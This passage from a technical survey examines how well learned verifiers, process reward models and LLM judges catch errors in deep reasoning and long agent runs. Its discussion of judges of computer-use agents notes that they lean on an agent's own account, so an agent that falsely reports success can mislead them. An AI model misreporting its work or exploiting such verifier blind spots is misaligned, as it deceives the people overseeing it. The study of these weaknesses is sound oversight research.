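The model optimistically assumes that a check always finds an error within its reach and never rejects a sound claim. It therefore shows that checking can work despite limited reach, but it leaves out the blind spots that make repeated checking fail.

### Turning step scores into one score

Multiplying a process reward model's step scores into one score for the solution does not require the steps to be independent. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, read each score as the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, and a long solution scores lower because it is less likely to be correct. But the step scores have to be accurate. If every step of a hundred-step solution should score 0.99 but gets 0.98, the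 product is 0.13 instead of 0.37.

Taking the minimum avoids this penalty by ignoring how many doubtful steps there are. A hundred steps that each score 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of 0.006. The minimum would rank that solution above a five-step solution with four certain steps and one that scores 0.9, although the shorter one is far more likely to be right.

In practice, the choice of how to combine step scores has often made little difference. Lightman and colleagues found only minor differences between the product and the minimum when selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, with the product slightly biased against solutions with more steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the minimum and the average both worked well, and adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. But these were standard mathematics problems, whose solutions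 tend to be short. The ones Fadeeva and colleagues sampled from a small model on the MATH benchmark averaged 8.4 steps. If each of eight steps scores 0.99, the product is still 0.92, so the penalty for length is small. Candidates for the same problem also tend to have similar lengths, which limits the effect on ranking. Similar lengths don't help when solutions must pass a fixed threshold. If every step scores 0.99 and the product must be above 0.5, no solution longer than 68 steps can pass.

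Many developers avoid human labelling by sampling continuations from each step and recording how many reach the right final answer. The scores of a model trained on these labels already reflect the earlier steps, so neither multiplying them nor taking the minimum suits it. If half the continuations succeed at each of ten steps, the solution's chance of success is about one half, but the product of the scores is about 0.001. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) confirmed this for several models trained on such labels.

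Multiplying step scores also rewards solvers for leaving steps out. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, and deleting any one of them raises the score to 0.63 if the other scores stay the same. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested this by deleting a step from one of 32 candidate solutions, rescoring it and checking whether the selection changed. Across seven reward models and two benchmarks, the selection changed an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length. The difference was small and statistically uncertain for the Qwen model, the only one for which Zheng analysed accuracy in detail. With that model and the unedited solutions, both methods picked 447 right answers out of 500 on one benchmark, while on the other the product picked 372 and the geometric mean 369. Accuracy on final answers can therefore be similar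 under the two rules even when they select different reasoning.

### What learning theory guarantees

A guarantee about whole solutions already accounts for errors adding up across steps. In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues count a verifier as wrong if it misjudges any step up to and including the first error. To fail on at most 5% of correct hundred-step solutions, a verifier can therefore wrongly reject only about 1 in 2,000 steps. If the right verifier is one of a million candidates, about 340 labelled solutions are still enough to find, with 95% confidence, a verifier that fails on at most 5% of solutions.

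That guarantee for "simple verifiers" does not hold outside the training distribution, and using the verifier can change the distribution. If the verifier marks step 7 as wrong, the solver will rewrite it and may keep trying until a version passes. By then, its solutions may look nothing like the training examples.

Balcan and colleagues' stronger, "trustable" verifiers avoid this: for most problems they reject every faulty solution. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of training problems needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random per problem, the number can grow in direct proportion to the number of candidates. For a million candidates, the worst case requires hundreds of thousands of examples. So many can be needed because an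 unfamiliar solution may be wrong or merely new, and a verifier that must never accept a wrong one has to reject both.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed distribution and count mistakes as they happen. The verifier sees solutions one at a time, in any order, and learns the right verdict after each. Placing the first error too late, or missing it, is a soundness mistake, while placing it too early is a completeness mistake. With a million candidate verifiers, a majority vote among those not yet ruled out makes at most about 20 mistakes. A verifier that is not allowed to make any soundness mistakes can be forced into nearly a million completeness mistakes. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, the worst case falls to on the order of a thousand.

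A reliable enough verifier can keep a solver's errors from compounding. A solver that gets each step right half the time writes a correct twenty-step solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step before the solver continues, the solver has a better than 99% chance of finishing with up to twelve attempts per step. With a learned verifier, the chance of a wrong solution depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, in which it accepts a wrong step.

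The two kinds of mistake can also make each other more likely. Balcan and colleagues construct a solver that almost never proposes a certain bad step, but becomes likely to propose it after the verifier wrongly rejects a good one. If a verifier is trained only on recordings of a perfect verifier at work, its training data contains no examples of this, because a perfect verifier rejects no good steps. Training on the solver's responses to the verifier's own verdicts fixes the problem, but someone has to supply the correct labels.

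Small scoring errors can build up during this kind of guided writing even if no verdict is plainly wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where two options are equally good at every step and the verifier slightly overrates one of them. The distribution of solutions drifts from the intended one, and the drift grows with the square root of the solution's length, so a solution a hundred times longer needs scores ten times more accurate to keep the drift the same. The solver can avoid this build-up by backtracking at random, guided by the same scores. Every solution in this example is acceptable, so the errors only affect how often each one is produced.

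All of Balcan and colleagues' guarantees assume a maximum solution length set in advance, and raising that maximum does not remove the need for labels on deeper problems. Their 2025 paper leaves open the case of arbitrarily long solutions. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), which studies how models learn to write chains of thought, also treats longer chains as a separate problem and keeps training and test lengths equal.

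Stronger assumptions about the verifier could close this gap. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each candidate verifier permits a particular set of axioms and accepts any solution that uses only those. Short solutions that together use every permitted axiom would then identify the right verifier for solutions of any length, because no candidate's rule changes with depth. A neural network has no comparable restriction on what it can learn from the same short solutions.

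## Judging a final answer

An overseer that sees only a problem and a final answer can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Otherwise it has to rely on features that happened to go with right answers in the problems it trained on. For (((2+3)×4)−6)×2 and a proposed answer of 32, recomputing takes four operations in order, and a problem of depth forty takes at least forty. Checking a feature takes much less work. The last operation here doubles a whole number, so any odd answer must be wrong, which rules out 31 but not 32, which is also wrong. That check is weak but works at any depth, while others work only on shallow problems. If no training problem had an answer above 100, an overseer could reject every larger answer without making a mistake in training, but it would make more and more mistakes as problems got deeper.

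Some answers, such as a route through a network, are easy to check without solving the problem, but checking the answer to a nested calculation usually requires doing the calculation.

One experiment in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* shows how to tell when a model is relying on cues. A small model judges whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. It applies the same layers several times, and information can move only one link per pass. After a single pass, the model has no information about whether a path of twelve links exists, so it should be right half the time, but models trained to give the right verdict after every pass were right 65% to 69% of the time. They had probably learned to guess from features such as the number of links in the network.

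The guessing hurt accuracy on longer paths. All the models trained on paths of up to five links. On paths of ten links, models trained to give a verdict after every pass did no better than chance, however many passes they made, while models trained only on their last verdict were right 84% of the time. Widening the models trained to give a verdict after every pass raised their training accuracy from 95% to 98% but left their accuracy on paths longer than five links at about 75%.

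### Equations deeper than those in training

Arabshahi and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of judgment. They gave their models an equation from algebra or trigonometry, with no working, to classify as true or false. At depth 4, for example, a model should classify (√1×1×y)+x = (1×y)+x as true and sec(x+π) = −1×sec(sec(x)) as false.

The transformer in the test read each equation as a string of symbols. The other main models were networks shaped like the equation, in which each operation combines the vectors for its inputs. Every addition uses the same parameters, and the equals sign compares the vectors for the two sides. The Tree-RNN is the simplest version, and the Tree-LSTM adds a memory to each operation. Arabshahi and colleagues' own design, the Tree-SMU, turns that memory into a small stack, so results from further down the equation remain available higher up.

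| Model | Accuracy, depths 1–7 | Accuracy, depths 8–19 | True equations rejected, shallow → deep | False equations accepted, shallow → deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 76% | 61% | 9% → 40% | 43% → 38% |
| Tree-RNN | 72% | 69% | 6% → 53% | 16% → 10% |
| Tree-LSTM | 83% | 78% | 2% → 27% | 15% → 18% |
| Tree-SMU | 83% | 80% | 2% → 23% | 13% → 17% |
| Always the commoner verdict | 60% | 52% | – | – |

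The false acceptance rates in the last column follow from the precision, recall and class balance that Arabshahi and colleagues report. In every model, false rejection grew much more than false acceptance. The Tree-RNN's accuracy fell by only three points, but it rejected more than half of the true deep equations.

The tree networks' design suggests a reason. They accept an equation when the vectors for its two sides are similar, and small errors in those vectors build up with every operation. The vectors for two equal sides therefore become less similar as the equation gets deeper, while those for two unequal sides remain different. This does not explain the transformer's results, since it has no such comparison built in and already accepted 43% of false equations at shallow depths.

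Depth explains only part of the change in error rates. The shallow error rates come from validation equations that closely resemble the training data, while the deep ones come from a separate test set generated with different settings. The Tree-LSTM and Tree-SMU were both about 93% accurate on the validation equations. They lost ten points on the test set at the same range of depths, and only another four to six points at depths 8 to 19. A supervisor who measured accuracy on held-out training data would have missed most of the decline, which occurred without any increase in depth.

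Generalizing from deep equations to shallow ones was easier. When Arabshahi and colleagues trained the Tree-SMU on equations of depths 5 to 13 and tested it on depths 1 to 4, it was 99% accurate.

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) got much better results on deeper problems in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. They fine-tuned a language model, RuleTaker, to judge whether a statement follows from facts and rules written in English. It reached 99% accuracy, and stayed above 95% on problems that needed longer chains of rules than any in training. But the deeper problems came from the same kind of generator as the training problems. Zhang and colleagues' test of BERT on a second generator showed that a high score on such problems can depend partly on statistical cues.

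### Computing deeper than in training

An overseer that recomputes answers has to be able to solve the problems, so research on solvers is relevant to how deep a problem it can judge. An ordinary transformer applies a fixed number of layers before it answers, however deep the problem is. A *looped* or *depth-recurrent* transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can make more passes on a deeper problem without new parameters.

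In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained tiny looped models, with 280 to 4,416 parameters, on nested expressions of depths 1 and 2. The expressions used Boolean logic, arithmetic on last digits, or list operations such as taking a maximum. The models then answered every test problem correctly at every depth from 3 to 30.

The models can do this because their design leaves them little else to learn. They count brackets to find the innermost expressions, look up the value of each one, substitute it and repeat until no brackets remain. From shallow examples, the models only have to learn how to count brackets and evaluate one operation, and both rules are the same at any depth. Their design is close to the kind of restriction that would let short solutions identify a verifier for solutions of any length.

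Looping alone does not have this effect. Ito and colleagues gave standard looped transformers the same training and supplied the number of passes each problem needed. At depth 3, these models scored 10–23% on arithmetic (chance is 10%) and 50–61% on Boolean expressions (chance is 50%). The purpose-built design also requires fully bracketed expressions, in which the order of operations is already marked. A proof or program written by another model rarely marks its structure so clearly.

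Models with less built-in structure can generalize somewhat beyond the depths they were trained on. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a depth-recurrent transformer trained on Boolean expressions of depths 1 to 8 was more than 90% accurate at depth 14. An ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters averaged 97% at the greater depths, compared with 95% for the recurrent model, so the result does not show that recurrence was necessary. Recurrence mattered much more on the network task. The ordinary transformer was 77% accurate on paths one link longer than in training and at chance on paths of eight links, which the recurrent model solved perfectly.

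Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied questions that require a chain of facts, such as who the spouse of a song's performer is. They trained looped models on an invented set of facts, using chains of up to 12 links. A model trained with six passes through its loop could handle chains of 14 links, and one trained with eight passes could handle 19. Both needed more passes on the longer chains than in training, but too many made their answers worse.

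Choosing the number of passes is therefore a problem for an overseer, and the choice affects which mistakes it makes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, analysed this for a simplified model that judges which points in a network are connected. Each pass triples the distance that information can travel, but training also leaves a slight bias towards treating all points alike, which builds up with every pass. The model therefore misses real connections if it makes too few passes and reports false ones if it makes too many. A model trained with three passes on four-point paths judged every pair correctly on sixteen-point paths when it made six passes, but failed with too few or too many.

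An overseer judging claims of connection would reject true claims with too few passes and accept false ones with too many. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can use the training problems alone to choose a number of passes that works on much harder networks. That would help a supervisor who has no labels for the harder networks, but the proof covers only this model and task.

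Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, looked for a warning sign that extra passes will make answers worse by measuring whether a model's internal state settles or keeps changing as it makes more passes. In one test, the models added pairs of 32-bit numbers that needed longer runs of carrying than in training, which makes the calculation deeper without making the input larger. The accuracy of one model whose state did not settle fell from 95% after 32 passes to 5% after 128.

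Penalizing movement on the last pass made some models settle. On Sudoku puzzles with more blanks than in training, a model trained with this penalty solved 19% with the number of passes used in training and 34% with more. A model trained without it solved 3%. A supervisor could measure settling without knowing any answers, but settling shows only that more passes will not change the model's answer. Viakhirev and colleagues point out that this answer can be wrong.

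Language models with ordinary architectures also gain less as problems move further from their training. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that combine several historical facts, such as putting four events in order. They counted only questions for which the model reliably knew every fact needed, so the remaining failures mostly came from combining the facts. They call the number of facts "depth", although looking up four dates and sorting them is not a chain of four dependent operations.

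| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failures with 4 facts | With 6 facts | With 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Questions with 2 and 4 facts | 25% | 60% | 74% |
| Questions with 2, 4 and 6 facts, longer training | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| Questions with 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts, longer training | 8% | 21% | 36% |

The last two rows are close to the comparison a good test needs, between training on shallow problems and training at all depths. The model could learn to combine eight facts, but training on up to six did not teach it to. The samples are small, with only 37 of the eight-fact questions counted for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues also found that the effect of depth largely disappeared in another model when it reasoned in writing before answering, which verifiers can also do.

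### Which mistakes a recomputing overseer makes

Suppose an overseer works out its own answer, gets it right with probability s, and accepts a proposed answer only if the two match. It then rejects right answers at a rate of 1−s. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is wrong in the same way. If m is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem agree, the false acceptance rate is

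(1−s) × m.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so m is 1 and the two error rates are equal. An overseer that evaluates Boolean expressions with 90% accuracy rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a question has many possible answers and mistakes are unrelated, m is close to 0, so the errors caused by a decline in s are almost all false rejections. This is roughly the pattern in the tree networks of Arabshahi and colleagues, which in effect work out both sides of an equation and compare them.

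The value of m therefore matters a great deal when problems are too deep for either model to solve reliably. Suppose the solver and the overseer are each right half the time, independently of each other:

- On yes-or-no questions, half of the accepted answers are right, so the check is worthless.
- With ten possible answers and mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, 90% of accepted answers are right.
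- If two wrong answers agree half the time because both models tend to make the same mistake, 67% of accepted answers are right.

An overseer trained on data similar to the solver's may make many of the same mistakes, and testing the overseer is likely to reveal this only if the wrong answers in the test come from the solver.

Even if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the check becomes useless once the overseer can only guess. If both models are right 10% of the time on problems with ten possible answers, the rate expected from chance, only 10% of accepted answers are right.

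### How a right answer can hide a deep mistake

An overseer can judge every final answer correctly and still pass solutions that contain mistakes, because a mistake does not always change the answer. A Boolean calculation shows how quickly the connection between mistakes and wrong answers can weaken with depth.

Take a tree of gates in which each gate is an AND or an OR, chosen by a fair coin, and the inputs are true or false with equal probability. Now flip one value somewhere in the tree. The gate above it combines this value with a second one. An AND gate passes the change on only if the second value is true, and an OR gate only if it is false. Because each type of gate is equally likely, the change passes with probability

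½ × P(second value is true) + ½ × P(second value is false) = ½.

The same holds at the next gate up, where both the type of gate and the second value are independent of everything below. A value d levels below the root therefore has to get through d gates, and flipping it changes the final answer with probability

2^−d.

A mistake one level down changes the answer half the time. Four levels down, it does so one time in 16, and ten levels down, one time in 1,024. Labeling solutions only by their final answers would therefore mark 1,023 of every 1,024 solutions with a mistake ten levels down as right.

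Mistakes can occur near the root as well as far from it, so the average effect also depends on the shape of the calculation. In a chain, each gate combines the previous result with one new input. In a balanced tree, each gate combines two branches of equal depth, so most gates are far from the root. If a solver makes one mistake, equally likely to be at any gate, the chance that it changes the answer is:

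| Depth | Chain | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 27% |
| 8 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 0.02% |

A solver can therefore seem equally accurate at every depth while its reasoning gets worse as depth increases. If it makes a mistake on 1% of the gates in a chain, its final answer is right at least 98% of the time however long the chain is, because later gates mask old mistakes about as fast as new ones appear, but only 37% of its hundred-gate solutions contain no mistakes.

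The same effect can make an overseer seem to compute more deeply than it does. If it evaluates only the last four gates of a chain and guesses the value entering them, it gets about 97% of answers right at any depth. This may have helped the models that did well on deep Boolean expressions, though those expressions also had branches, which leave more values to guess. This is another reason to exclude problems that a shorter calculation could solve from a test of depth.

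Some operations hide fewer mistakes. A NOT gate always passes on a change in its input, and so does addition. In the running example, writing 16 instead of 14 changes the result unless a second mistake cancels it. But multiplying by zero, taking a maximum and choosing between branches of a program can all hide mistakes. How much a right answer reveals about the reasoning therefore depends on the operations as well as the depth.

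Hidden mistakes don't matter to someone who wants only the truth value of one expression, but someone who reuses an intermediate result may reuse a wrong one. Training a solver to produce right final answers also rewards flawed reasoning whenever that reasoning still reaches the right answer.

### Judging long tasks from what is visible at the end

AI agents that operate computers pose a similar problem, because the screen can look right at the end of a task even if the agent skipped a step or did one wrongly. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of such agents. They collected 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps on websites, phones and desktop computers, and had three people label each run as a success or a failure. The annotators labeled a run a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the computer, even if the answer was right.

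Besides the final answer, the judges saw the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was 89.7% accurate. On 284 especially hard runs, 70% of which were failures, its accuracy was 69.7%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every run. Across all the judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one, and the most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task.

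Length seems to make this worse. When Sun and colleagues compared the judges with the human-written checking programs of three existing benchmarks, false acceptances were most common in long runs and in tasks whose outcome is hard to verify. Part of the reason may be that long runs fail more often. Suppose a judge accepts 25% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, whatever the length of the run. If 30% of short runs and 80% of long runs fail, the judge is 89% accurate on short runs and 79% accurate on long ones, and its false acceptances rise from 7.5 to 20 per hundred runs. Comparing false acceptance rates among failed runs of different lengths would show whether judges also miss a larger share of the failures in long runs.

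Another possible reason is that a judge cannot confirm what happened much earlier in a long task from the last few screenshots. The evidence is mixed. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. But these figures average over runs of all lengths, and sixteen screenshots still leave out most of a hundred-step run.

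Removing the text record had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and changing 22.7% of verdicts. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work, so an agent that wrongly reported success could mislead them. An agent's claim to have finished is a surface cue that works well on short, easy tasks, where the claim is usually true.

Training made judges much less lenient but only a little better at telling success from failure. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on about 97,000 examples, keeping only runs on which several strong judges agreed, and then trained it further on failures that looked like successes. On the hard runs, the share of failures it caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. Its overall accuracy rose by 21 points, largely because most of these runs were failures.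 The average of the two shares, which does not depend on how many runs fail, rose by only 6 points, from 56% to 62%.

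## Checking a solution step by step

A solution can reach the right answer despite mistakes in its steps. Process reward models score every step to detect those mistakes. If they scored steps as accurately at depth 30 as at depth 3, supervisors could label short solutions and rely on the models for long ones.

### How a process reward model learns to score steps

In practice, a step is a piece of text. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and the benchmark *ProcessBench* (2024) split solutions at blank lines, while *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) treats each sentence as a step. The number of steps therefore doesn't measure depth, since the whole running example has depth 4 but fits in one paragraph. If a solver puts more operations into each paragraph as problems get deeper, each step becomes harder to judge even if the number of steps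 stays the same.

Jia and colleagues build their model in the standard way, by adding a small classifier to a language model. The language model reads the solution once from start to finish, and at the end of each step the classifier turns its internal state into a probability. If y is the step's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and p is the predicted probability that the step is correct, training usually minimizes

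−y log p − (1−y) log(1−p),

which is small for confident right predictions and large for confident wrong ones.

The labels can come from people, programs or sampled continuations. Human labels are expensive. For *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 expert annotations of where solutions first go wrong. They mostly chose solutions on which repeated runs of their current verifier disagreed. Programs can supply labels only where the rules are formal, as in Chi and Wang's logic puzzles.

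To label a step by sampling, developers have a model continue the solution from that step several times. They then either record the share of continuations that reach the right answer or, as in *SCAN* (2025), mark the step "correct" if at least one does. In the running example, most continuations from 5×4=20 will reach 28, while most from 20−6=16 will end at 32. Sampling produces labels without anyone reading the steps, but it can't label steps in problems whose answers supervisors don't know.

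The verifier then reports the earliest step that scores below a threshold as the first error. If no step does, it accepts the solution. A verifier's score on *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of how often it accepts sound solutions and how often it correctly identifies the first error in flawed ones, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.

### Why sampled labels get noisier on deeper problems

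A sampled label measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer when it continues from a step. *SCAN* distinguishes this from whether the step itself is correct. The two diverge more when more steps remain. Suppose the model gets each remaining step right 95% of the time, any mistake makes the final answer wrong, and a step is labeled correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds.

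| Steps left | One continuation succeeds | A correct step gets the label "correct" | Continuations needed to raise that to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | nearly 100% | 2 |
| 30 | 21% | 86% | 13 |
| 60 | 5% | 31% | 64 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% | 505 |

Labels are least accurate on the early steps of deep solutions, because those steps have the most work left after them. In a flawless hundred-step solution, most early steps would be labeled "incorrect" and most late ones "correct". A reward model trained on such labels could learn to rate steps as correct because they are near the end, without checking them.

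Chance also matters more when success is rare. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the sampling can give a different number of successes. If each continuation succeeds 5% of the time, two equally good steps with eight continuations each get opposite labels about 45% of the time. The paper therefore treats the label as a count of successes out of a number of trials, to avoid taking one success in eight as the true rate.

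Wrong steps can also be labeled "correct", because a continuation may repair an earlier mistake, as *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps marked correct based on very few successful continuations behave like wrong steps with flipped labels, and harm training. One remedy, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), is to have a model read the continuation and mark the original step incorrect if the continuation had to fix it. This does not help when later operations hide a mistake that was never noticed. In the Boolean trees of the previous section, a wrong value far from the root leads to the right answer almost as often as a correct value does, so no number of continuations could distinguish them.

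Sampling also takes much more compute as solutions get longer, because both the number of starting points and the average length of a continuation grow. Eight continuations from every step of a ten-step solution add up to about 360 new steps, compared with about 39,600 for a hundred-step solution. *Beyond the First Error* reports using about 23,040 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each.

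Published scores fit this account, although they compare problem sets of different difficulty. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists *ProcessBench* results by source of labels. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on sampled labels scored 62.5 on school word problems but only 7.7 on the hardest olympiad-level set. A model of the same size and family trained on human labels fell from 68.2 to 44.3. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so noise may explain only part of the contrast. A newer 4-billion-parameter model trained on sampled labels cleaned with *SCAN*'s method fell less steeply than the first Qwen model, from 81.3 to 45.0.

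### Why step checking should carry over, and where the argument is weak

If the labels are perfect, the case for step checking rests on the earlier argument that 14×2=28 needs the same check whether it is the fourth step or the fortieth. This locality argument holds only if each step depends on just a few earlier results, and the operations and the size of the numbers stay the same as solutions get longer.

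It also assumes that the verifier can find the right earlier result. In the running example, a solver might double the 20 from the second step instead of the 14 from the third, and write 20×2=40. The multiplication is right and 20 is an earlier result, so the verifier can catch the mistake only if it knows which result the step should use. At step 4 there are three earlier results to choose from, and at step 40 there are thirty-nine. In a bare chain, the right one is always on the line above, but in other reasoning a step can depend on a result from much earlier. A sample proof in a 2026 study of proof checking by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, discussed below, has sixteen intermediate results and a longest chain of 12, and its fifteenth result relies on its second. A verifier trained on short solutions has no examples of steps that depend on results so far back.

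A step can be correct in itself but inherit an earlier error, as when 16×2=32 follows 20−6=16. Such steps fit the argument only if the labels stop at the first error. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* leaves their correctness undefined, but Chi and Wang, like *AutoPRM*, label every step after the first error as wrong. That rule also mislabels later steps if the solver notices the mistake, writes that 20−6 is really 14, and continues correctly.

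A step can also be true but unnecessary. If the solver adds 20÷2=10 after the second step and never uses it, a verifier that checks only truth will pass it. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for process reward models, includes such removable steps as a type of error. A model that reads from start to finish cannot reliably recognize them when it scores them, because it has not yet seen whether later steps use the 10. A solution may also consist entirely of valid steps but stop before reaching the answer. Balcan and colleagues define a verifier as checking only whether the steps are legitimate, not whether they complete the proof.

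Omitted cases are the clearest exception, because there may be no bad step to find. Suppose the running example is reversed, and the task is to find every x such that (((x+3)×4)−6)² = 196. A solver notes that the expression inside the square could be 14, works back through 20 and 5, and gives x=2 as a solution. Every line is true, but the solver has missed that the expression could also be −14, which gives x=−5. When squares are nested, the number of cases can double at each level, so deeper problems give the solver more cases to miss.

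A strict format can turn some omissions into errors on a single line. In the proof language that Arkoudas and Batzoglou use, the rule for arguing by cases requires the statement "A or B", an argument from A, and an argument from B. Leaving out either argument makes that line invalid, so a local check can catch the omission, but ordinary written mathematics has no such rule.

### Planted errors in solutions of seven to ten steps

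Chi and Wang tested how well five general-purpose models check individual steps, using the 100 solutions of seven to ten steps mentioned earlier. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often each model would find the first error if its mistakes on different steps were independent and the first error were always at step 4.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found | First error expected from independent mistakes |
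|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 16% |

GPT-4o was no better than a coin toss at judging steps. Both GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 found the first error about as often as expected from picking a step at random (10–14%).

To find a first error at step 4, a model has to accept three correct steps and then reject the fourth, so even a model that classifies single steps well will often fail. Four of the five models did about as well as their step accuracy predicts, or better. This casts doubt on Chi and Wang's conclusion that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. The gap between step accuracy and accuracy at finding the first error would widen with depth even if step accuracy stayed the same, so the gap does not by itself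 show that models classify steps less accurately in long solutions.

The planted errors provide little evidence about the weak points in the locality argument. In the 20,000 examples that Chi and Wang used for training, 54% of the errors are confusions among "and", "or", "exactly one of" and "equivalent to". A verifier can detect these from one step and its inputs. Missing prerequisites, circular reasoning and repeated steps together make up 15%.

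The reward model trained on these examples transferred weakly to mathematics. It scored 10.0 on *ProcessBench* after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after all 20,000. Even on logic problems, picking the most common of eight answers beat the Llama-based reward model on four of seven benchmarks, although the reward model had a slightly higher average (59.1% against 57.4%). Learning to check one kind of step does not seem to teach a model to check another, even before considering depth.

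### Proofs of thirty lines and of eight hundred

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of step checking at greater length. It uses proofs written in a small formal language, so a program can determine whether each line is valid. The main test has 300 proofs averaging 31 lines, half of them flawed. A model has to judge whether each proof is valid and, if it rejects one, identify the first error and classify it as a syntax error, a logic error or a type error (a rule applied to the wrong number or form of inputs).

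The 24 models ranged from 94% on this full task (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 23% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3). GPT-4o scored 51% when only the verdict counted, so most of its apparent skill on a yes-or-no test would be guesswork. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of them. The best models accepted flawed proofs more often than they rejected valid ones. Some models also rejected flawed proofs for the wrong reason, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 always located the first error when they correctly rejected a proof.

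Proof length made little difference in this range. For the ten best models, accuracy declined only gently up to about 50 lines, and the best of them stayed above 80% throughout. Some weaker models declined more steeply. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that length had similarly little effect, especially for top models, on a harder set with considerably longer proofs. These results support the locality argument, at least for explicit proofs in which every line names the results it uses.

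Its assumption that a model treats identical steps identically held up less well, because models applied the rule for checking a step differently depending on context, even if the rule itself doesn't depend on it. GPT-5 rejected a proof for skipping a double negation when applying one of De Morgan's laws (rules for negating "and" and "or"), then accepted a step with the same structure in another proof. GPT-5.2 was similarly inconsistent about whether B and "not B" count as each other's opposites. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when shown those inferences alone.

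A second test used 50 much longer proofs, from 720 to 987 lines. Each contained about 215 sections that reason from a temporary assumption, nested 5.3 levels deep on average. Only nine of the proofs had an error, exactly one each. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested the four models they considered strongest at the time.

| Model | Verdict right, short proofs | Verdict right, long proofs | Full task, long proofs |
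|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 48% | 44% |
| Always "correct" | 50% | 82% | 82% |

Every model did worse than one that accepts every proof. The scores do not show that the models judged individual lines any worse than on shorter proofs, although Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that the models failed to pick up the relevant structure. Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 15 wrong verdicts, and at most nine of them could be false acceptances, so it must have rejected at least six of the 41 correct proofs. If a model wrongly rejects 1% of correct 31-line proofs and its mistakes are independent, then at the same error rate per line it would reject about 24% of correct 839-line proofs, or ten out of 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have rejected at least 15 correct proofs, which is what we would expect if it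 wrongly rejected 1.7% of correct 31-line proofs.

Nesting may still have made the task harder, since a model has to track which assumptions hold at each line. The long proofs differ from the short ones in length, nesting and share of errors, and 50 proofs are too few to separate these causes. Testing long proofs with little nesting and short proofs with a lot would help.

No published study appears to have trained a process reward model on solutions up to a fixed number of steps and then tested it on much longer ones. *ProcessBench* results split by number of steps don't appear to exist either, and they would be hard to interpret because harder problems generally have longer solutions and wrong solutions usually have more steps than right ones. Step judgments held up well in *MPBench*'s results by error position, but those results cover only steps 2 to 10, with errors most common at step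 4. Studies of reward models trained on easy competition problems vary difficulty instead of depth.

### Changing what the verifier has to judge

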